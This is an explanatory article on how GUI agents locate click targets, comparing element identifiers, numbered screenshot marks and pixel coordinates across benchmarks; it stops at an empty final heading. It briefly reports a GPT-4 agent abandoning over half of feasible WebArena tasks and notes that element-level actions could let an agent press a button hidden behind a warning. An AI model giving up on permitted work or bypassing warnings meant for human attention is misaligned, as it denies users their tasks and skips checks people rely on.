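# How GUI Agents Locate What They Click: From Element Identifiers to Screen Coordinates

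## What an agent needs in order to press a button

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), which consists of the windows, menus, buttons and text fields that people use with a mouse, keyboard or finger. A user states a goal in ordinary language, such as renting a truck or saving a document under a new name, and the agent carries out the necessary clicks and keystrokes. At almost every step, the agent must identify its target in a form that the computer can act on. To press a Save button, for example, it can give the button's identifier from a list of the interface's elements, a number that other software has drawn on a screenshot, or a position in pixels.

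### The loop

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, describe the work of such an agent as a cycle. The agent builds a usable representation of the current screen, adds whatever it has kept from earlier steps, reasons about what to do next, ties that decision to an element or a coordinate, executes it, and checks whether it had the intended effect. Then it looks at the screen again. They write the choice made at step t as

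aₜ ~ π(g, oₜ, mₜ)

where g is the user's goal, oₜ the current observation, mₜ the memory of earlier steps and aₜ the action. The letter π stands for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and the ~ sign means that the policy gives probabilities from which the agent samples an action.

The model in a GUI agent produces only text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, takes screenshots, passes them to the model, reads its answer and moves the mouse.

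*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024), a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop computer, treats the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formalism for an agent that can see only part of the world it acts on. The full state includes files and background programs, but the agent gets only a snapshot of the screen or a text description of it, and learns what its last click did only from the next observation. The loop ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or when it runs out of steps (15 in the paper's experiments).

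Newer tests use much longer tasks. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks on Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. People needed 67.54 steps on average to finish one, compared with 15.0 for the *OSWORLD* reference tasks. Small error rates matter a good deal over that many steps. If a task took 67 clicks, an agent that hit the right target 99% of the time but could never recover from a miss would finish only about half of its tasks. Real agents can notice a wrong click and undo it, which is the purpose of the checking stage, but each recovery adds steps.

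### Planning and grounding

To press a button, an agent must decide what to press, which is called planning, and then find it on the screen, which is called grounding. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, separated the two in an experiment with SeeAct, a web agent that runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. GPT-4V looked at a screenshot and described the next action in words, such as moving the cursor over the "Find Your Truck" button and clicking. A separate step then had to match that description to one element of the page.

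When people did the grounding, reading each of GPT-4V's descriptions and picking out the element it meant, the model completed 51.1% of the tasks on live websites. There was a gap of 20 to 30% between the best automatic method and human grounding, so the model often had a sound plan but pressed the wrong element or none at all. The result with human grounding probably overstates the model's planning ability a little, since a person can make sense of a vague description. Even so, nearly half of the tasks failed for reasons that better grounding would not have fixed.

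Some systems split the work between two models. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a general model to write the plan and trains another, UGround, to return the coordinates of whatever the plan describes. Developers can then improve each model separately. Other systems use a single model, which may reason about the task and identify the target in one answer.

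The distinction between planning and grounding remains useful there, at least for diagnosing errors. If a user asks an agent to save and a print dialogue opens, the agent may have planned badly and decided to print, or it may have grounded badly and clicked the neighbouring Print icon when it was trying to save.

### What the agent can observe

On the web, much of the early work relied on the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's HTML. The tree nests paragraphs, links, buttons and input fields inside sections of the document, and each element has its own attributes. Programs can search the tree and act on any element in it. However, the tree is very long because it includes layout and styling details that are irrelevant to the task. Zheng and colleagues counted 423 HTML elements on one page, which took up 186,490 tokens (the units that a language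 model processes) as HTML but only 1,445 as an image.

The accessibility tree is usually more compact, and it covers desktop and mobile programs as well as web pages. It exists because of screen readers, which turn what is on a display into speech or braille for blind users. On old text-only computers, a screen reader could read the characters directly from the display's memory. This no longer worked with graphical interfaces, so for a time screen readers had to intercept drawing messages inside the operating system and use them to reconstruct what was on the screen. Because that reconstruction was hard to keep accurate, makers of operating systems gave programs a standard way to describe their own controls.

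Each node of the tree stands for one control or piece of content and holds its role (button, checkbox, list item), its name, its state (ticked, focused, disabled) and its position. A screen reader can announce "Save, button" from such a node without interpreting any picture, and a language model can read the same words. The interface for obtaining the tree depends on the system:

- Windows has Microsoft Active Accessibility and its successor from 2005, UI Automation, in which the desktop is the root of the tree and the open windows are its children.
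- macOS has the NSAccessibility protocol.
- Linux computers with the GNOME desktop, Ubuntu among them, have the Assistive Technology Service Provider Interface, or AT-SPI.

Shen and colleagues convert these sources, and their counterparts on phones, into one common format so that an agent finds the same fields everywhere. Much of a node's content still depends on the developer, and the conversion cannot fill in what an application leaves out. For example, a button without a name in the program's code has no name in the tree.

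A screenshot avoids that dependence. It is a grid of pixels, with x counted from the left edge and y from the top, and it shows every program that people can see. Shen and colleagues made screenshots alone their main setting because all six environments provide them, while the trees can be incomplete or missing. But a screenshot contains no roles, names or boundaries, so the model has to recognise a button by its appearance. The amount of information each source provides varies by platform, which is part of the reason Wu and Yang (2026), in *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk*, argue for treating web, mobile and desktop agents separately.

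The bounding box, the rectangle an element occupies on the screen, connects the element's entry in a tree to its place in the picture. *EntWorld* (2026), a test environment for business software, stores each element's box in a common form, as x, y, width and height, alongside an identifier and a text description.

### Two forms of action

Zheng and colleagues write an action on a web page as a triple (e, o, v), where e is the element, o is the operation and v is any value the operation needs. Typing a date into a form might be (date field, Type, 12/10/2023). For a plain click, v is empty. In this element-level control, the agent names the element and other software carries out the action on it. In *EntWorld*, the agent gives an element's identifier, and the harness matches it to the stored element to find where to act. On Windows, the harness can use UI Automation to trigger another program's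 button directly, without the mouse.

The alternative is coordinate-level control, in which the agent specifies a point instead of an element, as with click(300, 540) in *OSWORLD*. The harness moves the mouse to that pixel and clicks whatever is there. Models differ in how they write the point. *UI-Oceanus* (2026) reports that the Qwen2.5-VL models use pixels of the original screenshot, while their Qwen3-VL successors use a fixed scale from 0 to 1000.

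Both forms may end in the same physical click, but the position comes from different sources. The harness looks up an identifier's position in the tree, so the result is as accurate as the tree. When the model gives a point instead, it estimates the position from the image and can be a few pixels off.

*SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counts a predicted click as correct when the point lies inside the target's bounding box. For a box with left edge L, right edge R, top T and bottom B, a point (x, y) is a hit if L ≤ x ≤ R and T ≤ y ≤ B. Hit accuracy is the share of predictions that are hits. A point in the corner of the box counts as much as one in the centre, and a near miss gets no credit. This rule is fair for buttons, which generally respond the same way wherever they are clicked. It fits less well where the exact spot changes the result, as on a volume slider or between two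 letters in a line of text.

### One icon, three references

For example, a word processor might fill a 4K screen, which measures 3840 by 2160 pixels. Its toolbar has a 24-by-24-pixel Save icon, a picture of a floppy disk with no text on it or beside it. The icon's bounding box runs from x = 3012 to 3036 and from y = 64 to 88, so its centre is at (3024, 76). The icon covers 576 of the screen's 8.3 million pixels, or one in 14,400.

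An agent could refer to this icon in any of the following ways. The identifiers 47 and 12 are arbitrary and might change in the next observation.

| Reference | What the model receives | What it answers | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree node | A line of text: 47, button, "Save", enabled, x 3012, y 64, width 24, height 24 | Click element 47 | Finds node 47 and clicks the centre of its box, or triggers the button directly |
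| Numbered mark | The screenshot, with a box around the icon and the label 12 beside it | Click mark 12 | Looks up the box that belongs to label 12 and clicks its centre |
| Point | The plain screenshot | Click (3024, 76) | Moves the mouse to that pixel and clicks |

The tree node can name a button that the screen shows only as an icon. Xie and colleagues give an example from LibreOffice, where the printer icon on the toolbar corresponds to a tree node named "Print". If the developers had left out the name, the model would receive an unnamed button and would have to guess its function from the buttons around it.

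With a mark, the model looks at an image, as it would for a point, but answers with a number, as it would for a tree node. Other software must first find the icon and draw the box, and the label has to sit close to a tiny icon without hiding it or the icons around it.

The point needs no such preparation, but it must be accurate. A click aimed at the icon's centre misses the icon if it lands more than 12 pixels off horizontally or vertically, which is about 0.3% of the screen's width.

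### From 2017 to 2026

Agents were acting at the pixel level by 2017, when Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, in *World of Bits*, trained them to complete tasks on web pages with low-level mouse and keyboard actions. The agents learned partly by imitating human demonstrations and partly by trial and error with rewards. Identifiers nevertheless became the usual choice for later web agents, especially once developers began building on language models that could read HTML but not images. At the start of 2024, Cheng and colleagues reported that most existing agents worked from extracted text such as HTML.

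Set-of-mark prompting introduced numbered marks in 2023, alongside models that accepted images, and Zheng and colleagues soon tried the marks on web pages. Later, in 2024, Gou and colleagues surveyed the field and found that most agents still selected from a list of HTML elements or labelled boxes.

By then, coordinates were coming back into use. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups trained models, including SeeClick and UGround, to point at a described target in a screenshot, and companies adopted the approach for their products. In *CUA eval extra information*, OpenAI explains that it had to run web tests of its computer-using agent in its own browser, with a visible search bar and back button, because the model had no separate navigation commands and had to click these controls. In The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, Casey Chu, a member of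 the ChatGPT agent team, traces the project back to around 2017 and says its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2".

Combining methods became common in 2026. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work, gives agents both a screenshot and an accessibility tree in its main experiments. *WindowsWorld* (2026) compares plain screenshots, screenshots with marks, and screenshots with an accessibility tree. The action format of Shen and colleagues accepts a pixel position, a normalised position or a node identifier in the same field. *StateAct* relies less on the screen, as its main agent works on files and program data through code and calls a screenshot-and-click helper in only 28 of 108 tasks.

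Agents have meanwhile become much better at working from screenshots alone. In 2024, no model that Xie and colleagues tested on *OSWORLD* completed more than 12.24% of the tasks, even with the help of trees and marks, while people completed 72.36%. On the longer tasks of Shen and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68.5% from screenshots alone, compared with 77.3% for people, though it still trailed people by more than 25 points on iOS and macOS.

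## Choosing an element by its identifier

In element-level control, the harness gives the model a list of elements at each step, and the model names its target by an identifier from that list. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calls this an n-way classification problem because the model chooses one of n known options. The model does not have to work out where a button is on the screen, but it cannot refer to anything missing from the list.

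### One step, from tree to click

Suppose that a user asks an agent to delete a draft in a web-based email program. A typical step runs as follows:

1. The harness asks the browser for the page's accessibility tree.
2. It drops the nodes that the agent is unlikely to need. *WebCanvas* (2024), a test of agents on live websites, filters them by tag, by whether they are visible and usable, and by their text or image content.
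3. It numbers the remaining elements and writes each one as a short line of text, such as `[42] button "Delete draft"`. It also keeps a record of which element each number stands for.
4. The model reads the user's goal and the list, and answers `click [42]`.
5. The harness looks up 42 in its record and clicks that element.

At the next step, the harness reads the page again and produces a new list. In *ANGLER* (2026), a test of web agents, identifiers are valid only for the current observation, so 42 may refer to a different element after the click. Agents in this test can also use an identifier to hover over an element, type into it, clear it or scroll it. The agent in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) also receives some lines without identifiers, which it can read but not act on.

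### Clicking the box or pressing the control

The harness can carry out `click [42]` by clicking the mouse at the centre of the element's bounding box. The action still uses a coordinate, but the model doesn't choose it. Several phone agents work this way. According to *SPA-Bench* (2024), a test of smartphone agents, AppAgent takes its touch points from an XML description of the screen and M3A takes them from the accessibility tree. MobileAgent gets only a screenshot, so it finds them by recognising text and icons.

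Alternatively, the harness can trigger the control's press action without coordinates, through the browser or the operating system's accessibility interface.

The two routes can have different results when something covers the button. A mouse click goes to whatever is on top, so if a cookie notice covers the Delete button, the notice receives the click. A direct call can still reach the button. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) points out that actions on DOM elements let an agent operate an element that is not visible. This can save steps, but an agent might also do something that a person at the same screen could not, such as pressing a button behind a warning that people are meant to answer first.

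An agent can read a tree without using element-level control. In *A11y-Compressor*, Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that receives a text list of elements with their positions and sizes but answers with a mouse command containing pixel coordinates. The model copies or calculates the point itself, and can get it wrong. The usual list gives the top-left corner of each box, where a click may miss a control with an irregular shape, so Takeshita and colleagues replaced the corners with centres.

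### From mouse positions to numbered lists

The mouse-and-keyboard agents of *World of Bits* (2017) worked mostly on MiniWoB, a collection of small web tasks. Each page measures only 160 by 210 pixels, but that still gives an agent 33,600 positions to click. The agents learned to complete a range of the tasks, but Shi and colleagues concluded that they still performed far worse than humans.

A year later, *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) replaced mouse positions with two actions, Click(e) and Type(e, t), where e is a leaf of the DOM tree (an element with no others inside it) and t is a piece of text from the user's goal. MiniWoB pages have roughly 10 to 50 elements, so the agent had far fewer options to try. This helped because the agent received a reward only at the end of a task, so it had to find a complete correct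 sequence by trial and error before it could learn from it.

Liu and colleagues narrowed the search further with workflows, which are outlines that software derives from human demonstrations. A workflow for forwarding an email might be to click an email title, click a Forward button, type an address into a textbox and click Send. While exploring, the agent tried only actions that fit a workflow. With 3 to 10 demonstrations per task, it beat the *World of Bits* system, which had used about 200, on all but two of the tasks tested. On an airline's flight search form, it earned an average reward of 0.97 out of 1 after a single demonstration, compared with 0.57 for the older system after about 80.

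It is hard to tell how much of this came from the element actions, because Liu and colleagues also changed the neural network and the training method. In their most striking result, workflows needed over 100 times fewer demonstrations than imitation did, but both methods used element actions. They also tested only the 40 of MiniWoB's 80 public tasks that fitted their two actions. The limits of clicking on elements only partly explain why they left out the rest, since many of those tasks needed specialised reasoning, such as calculating the angle between two lines.

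In 2022, Humphreys and colleagues returned to mouse and keyboard actions. Their agent chose a cursor position from a 51 by 51 grid, and it learned from 2.4 million human demonstrations as well as from rewards. It matched the average human score across 104 tasks in MiniWoB++, an extended version of the collection. Although it acted by coordinate, the agent relied on the DOM to understand the page. It received a list of DOM elements along with a screenshot, and removing the list cut performance by 75%, far more than removing the screenshot did.

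The researchers also built a version that clicked on DOM elements directly. It did worse than the mouse version, partly because it could not drag, highlight text or click a particular spot in a drawing. The comparison also somewhat favored the mouse version, because the human demonstrations consisted of mouse movements, which the element version could not imitate, and the researchers had not tuned the agent for element actions.

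Language models made it practical to choose elements on longer and messier pages. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites and recorded each action as a target element plus an operation: click, type or select an option. Its agent, MindAct, chose the element in two stages. First, a small language model with 86 million parameters scored every element against the task and the previous actions, and kept the best 50. A larger model then answered multiple-choice questions, each with up to five elements and a "None" option. If it picked elements from several groups, the harness sorted those elements into new groups and repeated the process. With one pick from every group, 50 candidates would take 13 questions, with ten in the first round, two in the second and one in the last.

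On new tasks from familiar websites, a model that chose the target element from multiple-choice options got 41.0% of steps right, compared with 17.5% for a model of the same size that had to write out the element itself. The best version of MindAct got 52.0% of steps right on these tasks and 38.9% on unfamiliar websites, but no version completed more than 7.1% of whole tasks. The first stage left the correct element out of its top 50 in 11 to 15% of cases, and the larger model could not recover it.

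*WebArena*, which appeared a month after *Mind2Web*, let agents act on working copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service. In its accessibility-tree format, each line gives an element's number, role, text and properties. An agent that reads `[1582] Add to Cart` can answer `click [1582]`. The environment also accepts (x, y) positions, so different kinds of agents can take the same test.

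The best agent in the original experiments used GPT-4 with the numbered tree and completed 14.41% of the 812 tasks, while people completed 78.24% of a sample. Many of the agent's failures had little to do with finding elements. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. *ANGLER* still uses a version of the numbered tree format from VisualWebArena, a later test with more visual tasks.

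*AppAgent* (2023) applied element-level control to smartphones. The agent receives a screenshot and an XML file describing the interactive elements, and it acts through functions such as tap(5), which taps element 5, and swipe(21, "up", "medium"), which swipes upwards on element 21. A few such functions cover much of what people do on a phone. The element numbers also appear on the screenshot, so they serve as both identifiers and marks.

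### The cost of a long list

The model has to read the list of elements at every step, and web pages can be very long. Zheng and colleagues counted 186,490 tokens of HTML on one page, about 440 per element and 129 times as many as in its screenshot. That page was unusually large. In their cleaned version of the *Mind2Web* data, pages averaged between 91,000 and 129,000 tokens as HTML and between 4,200 and 4,700 as images, so the HTML took 21 to 30 times as many tokens.

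These figures are for raw HTML, which few agents now read in full. Some pages are too long to fit in many models' input. Bai and colleagues cite work on Agent-E, a web agent, in which a raw DOM could reach 800,000 tokens and a typical task took about 25 language model calls. Sending a DOM of that size with every call would use 20 million tokens on one task.

The remedy that needs the least computation is to filter the elements with fixed rules. Deng and colleagues kept only elements that were visible and carried enough meaning, which cut the average page from 1,135 elements to 580. The correct target remained in 94.7% of cases, so even this fairly mild filter made about one step in 19 impossible. A safer rule removes only repeated text. Accessibility trees often give a button's text twice, as the button's name and again as a text node inside it. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always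 Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes a filter that deletes the second copy without calling a model or changing any identifier. The filter keeps the text node in headings, paragraphs and similar elements, where it may be the main copy of the text people read.

Another approach is to shorten each line. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) compares two lists of the same shop administration page. Element 12 is `button 'All Store Views' hasPopup: menu` in the longer list and `<button> "All Store Views"` in the shorter one. The shorter line saves a few tokens but omits the fact that the button opens a menu. Element 10, a link without a name, is missing from the shorter list, so the agent cannot click it.

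Filters can also take the task into account, as MindAct's first stage did. FocusAgent, which Bai and colleagues describe, picks out the relevant lines of the accessibility tree at each step. It removes more than half of the tree on average, and often more than 80%. However, an agent exploring an unfamiliar program may not yet know which lines it will need.

Takeshita and colleagues compared this kind of selection with a method that reorganises the tree. Their software first lists dialogue boxes separately from the page behind them. It then merges duplicates, removes irrelevant elements and shortens long text. Finally, it groups the remaining elements into regions such as the main content or the application launcher. They tested this method on 358 *OSWORLD* tasks with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that can run on a user's own hardware.

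| What the agent received | Average tokens | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | not compared | 7.0% |
| Full list from the accessibility tree | 8,758 | 15.6% |
| Lines selected by a second model (LineRetriever) | 3,096 | 15.1% |
| Reorganised and compressed list | 1,910 | 20.7% |

The list shrank most in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, from 30,181 tokens to 3,438. Simple system tasks had less to remove because their lists started at only 820 tokens.

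The gain of about 18 tasks out of 358 does not seem to come only from shortening the list. LineRetriever cut the list by almost two-thirds and did no better than the full version. When Takeshita and colleagues only removed redundancy, the agent again completed 15.6% of tasks. Combining the steps worked better than any single step, perhaps because it revealed information that the original list had obscured. In one task, a privacy notice covered a flight booking page. The full list put the notice and the page on the same level, and the agent tried to fill in the form behind the notice. With the reorganised list, it dealt with the notice first.

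There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The researchers wrote their rules after studying screens from the same kinds of application as in the test, and they counted a task as complete if either of two attempts succeeded. The agent answered in coordinates, so the experiment measures how much a better list helps it read the screen and is weaker evidence about choosing by identifier. The low score for screenshots is also partly due to the model, since stronger models in 2026 do far better from screenshots alone.

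### Three difficult targets

An email program may show a Delete button beside every message. Two of them might appear in the list as `[17] button "Delete"` and `[23] button "Delete"`. The harness can tell them apart by number, but these lines don't show the model which button belongs to which message. Zhou and colleagues write that identifiers remove the need for disambiguation, but this is true only once the model has determined which element to select.

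Zheng and colleagues found this problem on a real page with several "Schedule" buttons whose HTML was identical. Given such options as text, their model tended to choose the first one that seemed to fit. An agent that always did this would delete the first message in the inbox, whichever one the user meant. Surrounding text can help distinguish the options. MindAct describes each candidate with the text of the elements directly above and below it in the tree, which may include the message's subject. A filter that removes surrounding text to save tokens can therefore create the ambiguity.

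An identifier may match more than one element. When an app's developers have not supplied an ID, AppAgent builds one from the element's class, size and content. Two Delete buttons of the same size would therefore get the same identifier, and the harness would need something else, such as their order or position, to tell them apart.

Why a list item that is not yet on the screen lacks an identifier depends on how the page works. Some pages load a whole list at once and show only part of it, so the item has an element in the tree, but the harness may have left it out. *WebArena*, for example, has an option that shortens the input by limiting the observation to what is currently in view. Turning that option off would give the item an identifier again. Other pages create items only as the user scrolls towards them. If an inbox has created only its first 50 messages, message 300 has no element,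 and no filter setting will give it an identifier. The agent has to scroll, wait for the page to add more messages and read the new list. In *ANGLER*, the agent can also scroll by identifier, by naming the container that holds the list.

A drawing canvas is a more lasting problem. On the web, a canvas is a single element in which a program can paint anything. A diagram with 30 shapes may appear in the tree as one node, so the agent can name the canvas but none of the shapes. Scrolling does not help, because the shapes exist only as pixels. If the agent answers `click [8]` for the canvas, a harness that clicks the centre will hit whatever is there. Drawing a line is harder still, because it needs a start point and an end point, and neither has its own element.

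The MiniWoB++ tasks partly hide this difficulty. Humphreys and colleagues found that the shapes appeared in the DOM, so their agent could get information about them without looking at the picture. They warned that this would not be true of computer use in general.

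## Choosing a numbered mark on the screenshot

Marks are numbered boxes that software draws on a screenshot. They are an intermediate stage between identifiers and coordinates, because the model works from pixels but still chooses from a fixed set of options. Marks suited the models of 2023 and 2024, which could often recognise a button in an image but were poor at giving its position.

### Set-of-mark prompting

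Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, developed the method on photographs and videos rather than software. It needs no training and has four steps:

1. Image-segmentation models divide the picture into regions, such as a laptop, a lamp and a chair.
2. An algorithm finds a place for each region's label, starting with the smallest region. It puts the label as far as possible from the region's edges and avoids areas that smaller regions already occupy. If the label would hide nearly the whole region, it goes slightly to one side.
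3. The model receives the marked picture with a question and answers with a number.
4. Software looks up the region that belongs to that number.

The marks have to be "speakable", meaning that the model can write them in its answer, as it can with "9" but not easily with a brush stroke. They must also differ from what is already in the picture. Yang and colleagues advise against using numbers on an image full of arithmetic. That advice is hard to follow on software screenshots, since spreadsheets and calendars are also full of numbers.

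When asked to find the object that a phrase describes, GPT-4V was right 25.7% of the time by writing coordinates and 86.4% of the time by choosing a numbered mark. The test covered only 177 objects in 100 photographs. Writing coordinates was also harder in this test than it is for a GUI agent, because GPT-4V had to produce a box that closely matched the correct one, whereas a click needs only one point inside the target.

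In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the segmentation model's regions with the correct outlines from the dataset. The score for how well the chosen region matched the target rose from 75.6 to 90.1. So more than half of the original shortfall from 100 came from regions that the segmentation model had missed or drawn badly, which a better language model could not have corrected.

### SeeAct's comparison on web pages

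In January 2024, Zheng and colleagues tried marks on web pages as part of their SeeAct experiments. They compared four ways of matching GPT-4V's description of the next action to an element:

- **Attributes:** The model writes the target's type and text, such as a button reading "Find Your Truck", and software searches the DOM for it. If several elements match, the model picks one.
- **Marks:** Software draws a box around each candidate element, with a number at its bottom-left corner. The model gives the number, or "NA" if its target has no box.
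- **Textual choices:** The model answers a multiple-choice question in which each option is the HTML text of a candidate.
- **Human grounding:** A person picks out the element. Zheng and colleagues call this the oracle.

The numbered marks and the textual choices covered the same candidates, the 50 elements that MindAct's ranker scored highest, split into groups of 17. The comparison used 30 tasks from each of three parts of the *Mind2Web* data. The figures are the percentage of steps where both the element and the operation were correct.

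| Grounding method | New tasks on known websites | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Marks | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Textual choices | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Human grounding | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

The attribute search did poorly because many elements have no text, or have their text in a neighbouring element. More surprisingly, marks did only about half as well as textual choices. Gaps in the ranker's list cannot explain this difference, since both methods used that list.

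To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action but chosen the wrong mark. In 54% of them, the target had no box or no label, and the model made up a label instead of answering "NA". In the other 46%, it found the right box but gave the wrong label, often that of an adjacent element.

The set-up may have encouraged the invented labels. Fifty candidates in groups of 17 make three groups, and the target can be in only one of them. If each group had its own marked screenshot, the correct answer was "NA" for at least two of the three, and the model could invent a label each time. Label design also affected step success, which in a separate test ranged from 17.2% with single letters to 24.3% with numbers in the same corner.

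The live-website experiment did not include marks. The agent completed 37.8% of the 90 tasks with textual choices and 51.1% with human grounding, a difference of about 12 tasks. On recorded pages, it completed only 3.3% and 13.3% of whole tasks, respectively. Each recorded task has a single accepted route, although a real website usually offers several.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that grounding was a major bottleneck, and there is fairly strong evidence that GPT-4V's planning was ahead of its grounding. Human grounding led to 2.6 to 4.7 times as many correct steps as grounding with numbered marks. More than a third of steps still failed with human grounding, though some of these may have been valid alternatives to the recorded route.

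Zheng and colleagues tested marks with one model on 90 tasks, and only on elements that the ranker had selected, so their result is too narrow to show that marks don't work on interfaces. The textual choices also gave the model each element's HTML, while a mark gave it only a number and a box, so the poor result could be due to the marks themselves or to the missing text.

### Reading the boxes from the screenshot

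SeeAct took its boxes from the web page's code. The accessibility tree can supply them for desktop and mobile programs, but then marks are only available where the tree is. *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes OmniParser, a set of models from Microsoft that removes this requirement by finding the boxes in the image itself.

First, a detection model looks for regions that a user could click. The researchers trained it on screenshots of about 67,000 web pages, using boxes from each page's DOM as the correct answers, so OmniParser relied on DOM trees in training but does not need one in use. Next, a text-recognition module finds text. The software merges the two sets of boxes, drops those that overlap by more than 90%, and numbers the rest, placing each number where it covers as little of the other boxes as possible.

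Another model writes a short description of each icon. Before it was trained on about 7,000 examples, this model tended to describe shapes, as in "a grey and white image of a gear wheel". Afterwards, it described the same icon as "Settings". The agent's main model then receives the marked screenshot along with a numbered list of these descriptions and the recognised text.

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the list. They gave GPT-4V 112 marked screenshots with instructions such as "click on the minimize button", where the target always had a box. The model gave the right number 70.5% of the time from the screenshot alone and 93.8% of the time with the descriptions. On screens with more than 40 boxes, the descriptions raised its accuracy from 62.0% to 90.0%. This suggests that much of the trouble in SeeAct came from linking a number to a small picture, and that a little text helps.

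The results on *Mind2Web* point the same way. With OmniParser's marks and descriptions, GPT-4V got 39.4% of steps right on known websites, 36.5% on new ones and 42.0% in new subject areas, close to double SeeAct's marks or better. The two experiments used different samples of tasks, and OmniParser also marked everything it detected instead of a ranked selection, so the descriptions may not deserve all the credit. (The OmniParser paper lists SeeAct's marks at 32.7% on new websites. Zheng and colleagues report 13.9% there, and 32.7% is their result for textual choices.)

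*OmniParser V2* (Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same approach but was trained on more detection data and more icon descriptions. It is better at finding small elements, and it takes 60% less time because the description model works on smaller images. Using it, GPT-4o scored 39.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of tiny targets on high-resolution screens, compared with 0.8% when it gave coordinates unaided.

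### The detector's ceiling

If an agent can only answer with a mark, its accuracy depends on two things:

hit accuracy = b × s

Here b is the share of targets with a usable box (one whose centre lies on the target), and s is the share of those for which the model picks the right number. Since s cannot exceed 1, hit accuracy cannot exceed b. If a detector gave usable boxes to 80% of targets, an agent whose model picked the right number 93.8% of the time would hit about 75% of all targets, and one whose model always picked the right number would hit 80%.

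An agent can miss its target even when a box covers it. In one of OmniParser's failures, the task was to click "MORE", a link at one end of a longer passage. The text-recognition module put a single box around the whole passage, so the click landed in the middle and missed the link. In another, the description model processed a three-dot menu icon without its surroundings and labeled it a loading indicator. On a screen with seven similar switches for seven alarms, GPT-4V could not find the one for 7:30.

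*GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports uneven results with OmniParser V2. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GPT-4o with the parser hit 56.8% of text targets but only 11.6% of icons. These scores don't separate missing boxes from wrong choices, so b can't be calculated from them. Still, the parser helped much less with icons, where an agent can least rely on reading the screen.

An accessibility tree can fill some of the gaps. *Windows Agent Arena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested marks from several sources on 154 Windows tasks. GPT-4V completed 12.5% of them with OmniParser's marks and 19.5% with the addition of boxes from the Windows accessibility tree, but the same addition slightly lowered GPT-4o's score, from 9.4% to 8.6%. Reading the tree could also take from a few seconds to several minutes on a complex screen.

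An agent can also do without a detector by numbering areas of the screen instead of elements. *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs* (2025) describes an 8-by-8 grid with a number in each cell. The model names the cells that contain the target's left, right, top and bottom edges. Software then enlarges that area and draws a new grid on it, and the model answers again. Every part of the screen has a number, but the cells may be too coarse. On a 4K screen, each first-round cell measures 480 by 270 pixels. Even if the first round narrowed the search to one cell, each second-round cell would cover about 60 by 34 pixels of the original screen. The 24-pixel Save icon from the earlier example could sit in a corner of such a cell, and a click at the cell's centre would miss it.

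### Marks with newer models

By 2026, researchers could compare marks with other inputs on models that read screens much better than earlier ones. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tests agents on professional programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel. Its basic tasks involve one function, such as changing an image's brightness, and its longer tasks combine several. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed with a plain screenshot, a screenshot plus the accessibility tree, and a marked screenshot.

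| Model | Basic: plain | Basic: tree | Basic: marks | Longer: plain | Longer: tree | Longer: marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.9 | 45.1 | 36.4 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 19.1 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 34.6 | 24.2 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 | 18.2 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.2 | 16.9 | 10.7 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Marks beat the plain screenshot in nine of the ten comparisons. The tree usually beat marks on basic tasks, but marks did better on longer tasks for every model. The reason for this change is not obvious, and scores on the longer tasks were so low that some of the differences reflect only a few successes.

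Agents in *ProSoftArena* could also fall back on coordinates. The prompt for one setting told them to use an element's number whenever possible and to give a screen position only if the target had no number, and it warned that positions were highly inaccurate. Agents working with marks still tended to give a number when their target had none. *ProSoftArena* calls these unnumbered controls "visible-but-unclickable". GPT-4V had made a similar error two years earlier, when it invented labels instead of answering "NA". A fallback therefore helps only if the model recognises when to use it.

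Models that point well have less need of marks. Fu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 hit 74.8% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, including 63.4% of the icons, by giving coordinates directly. GPT-4o with OmniParser V2 scored far lower, but this compares different models and does not show how GPT-5.5 would do with marks. Still, a detector now has to be very good to avoid limiting the model's accuracy.

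GUI-Lens keeps the detected boxes but uses them as hints. The model receives a list of boxes and their positions, and it may still click somewhere not on the list. GPT-5.5 reached 87.9% with GUI-Lens. The system also enlarges parts of the screen and can check proposed clicks, so the hints account for only part of the gain.

### A crowded toolbar

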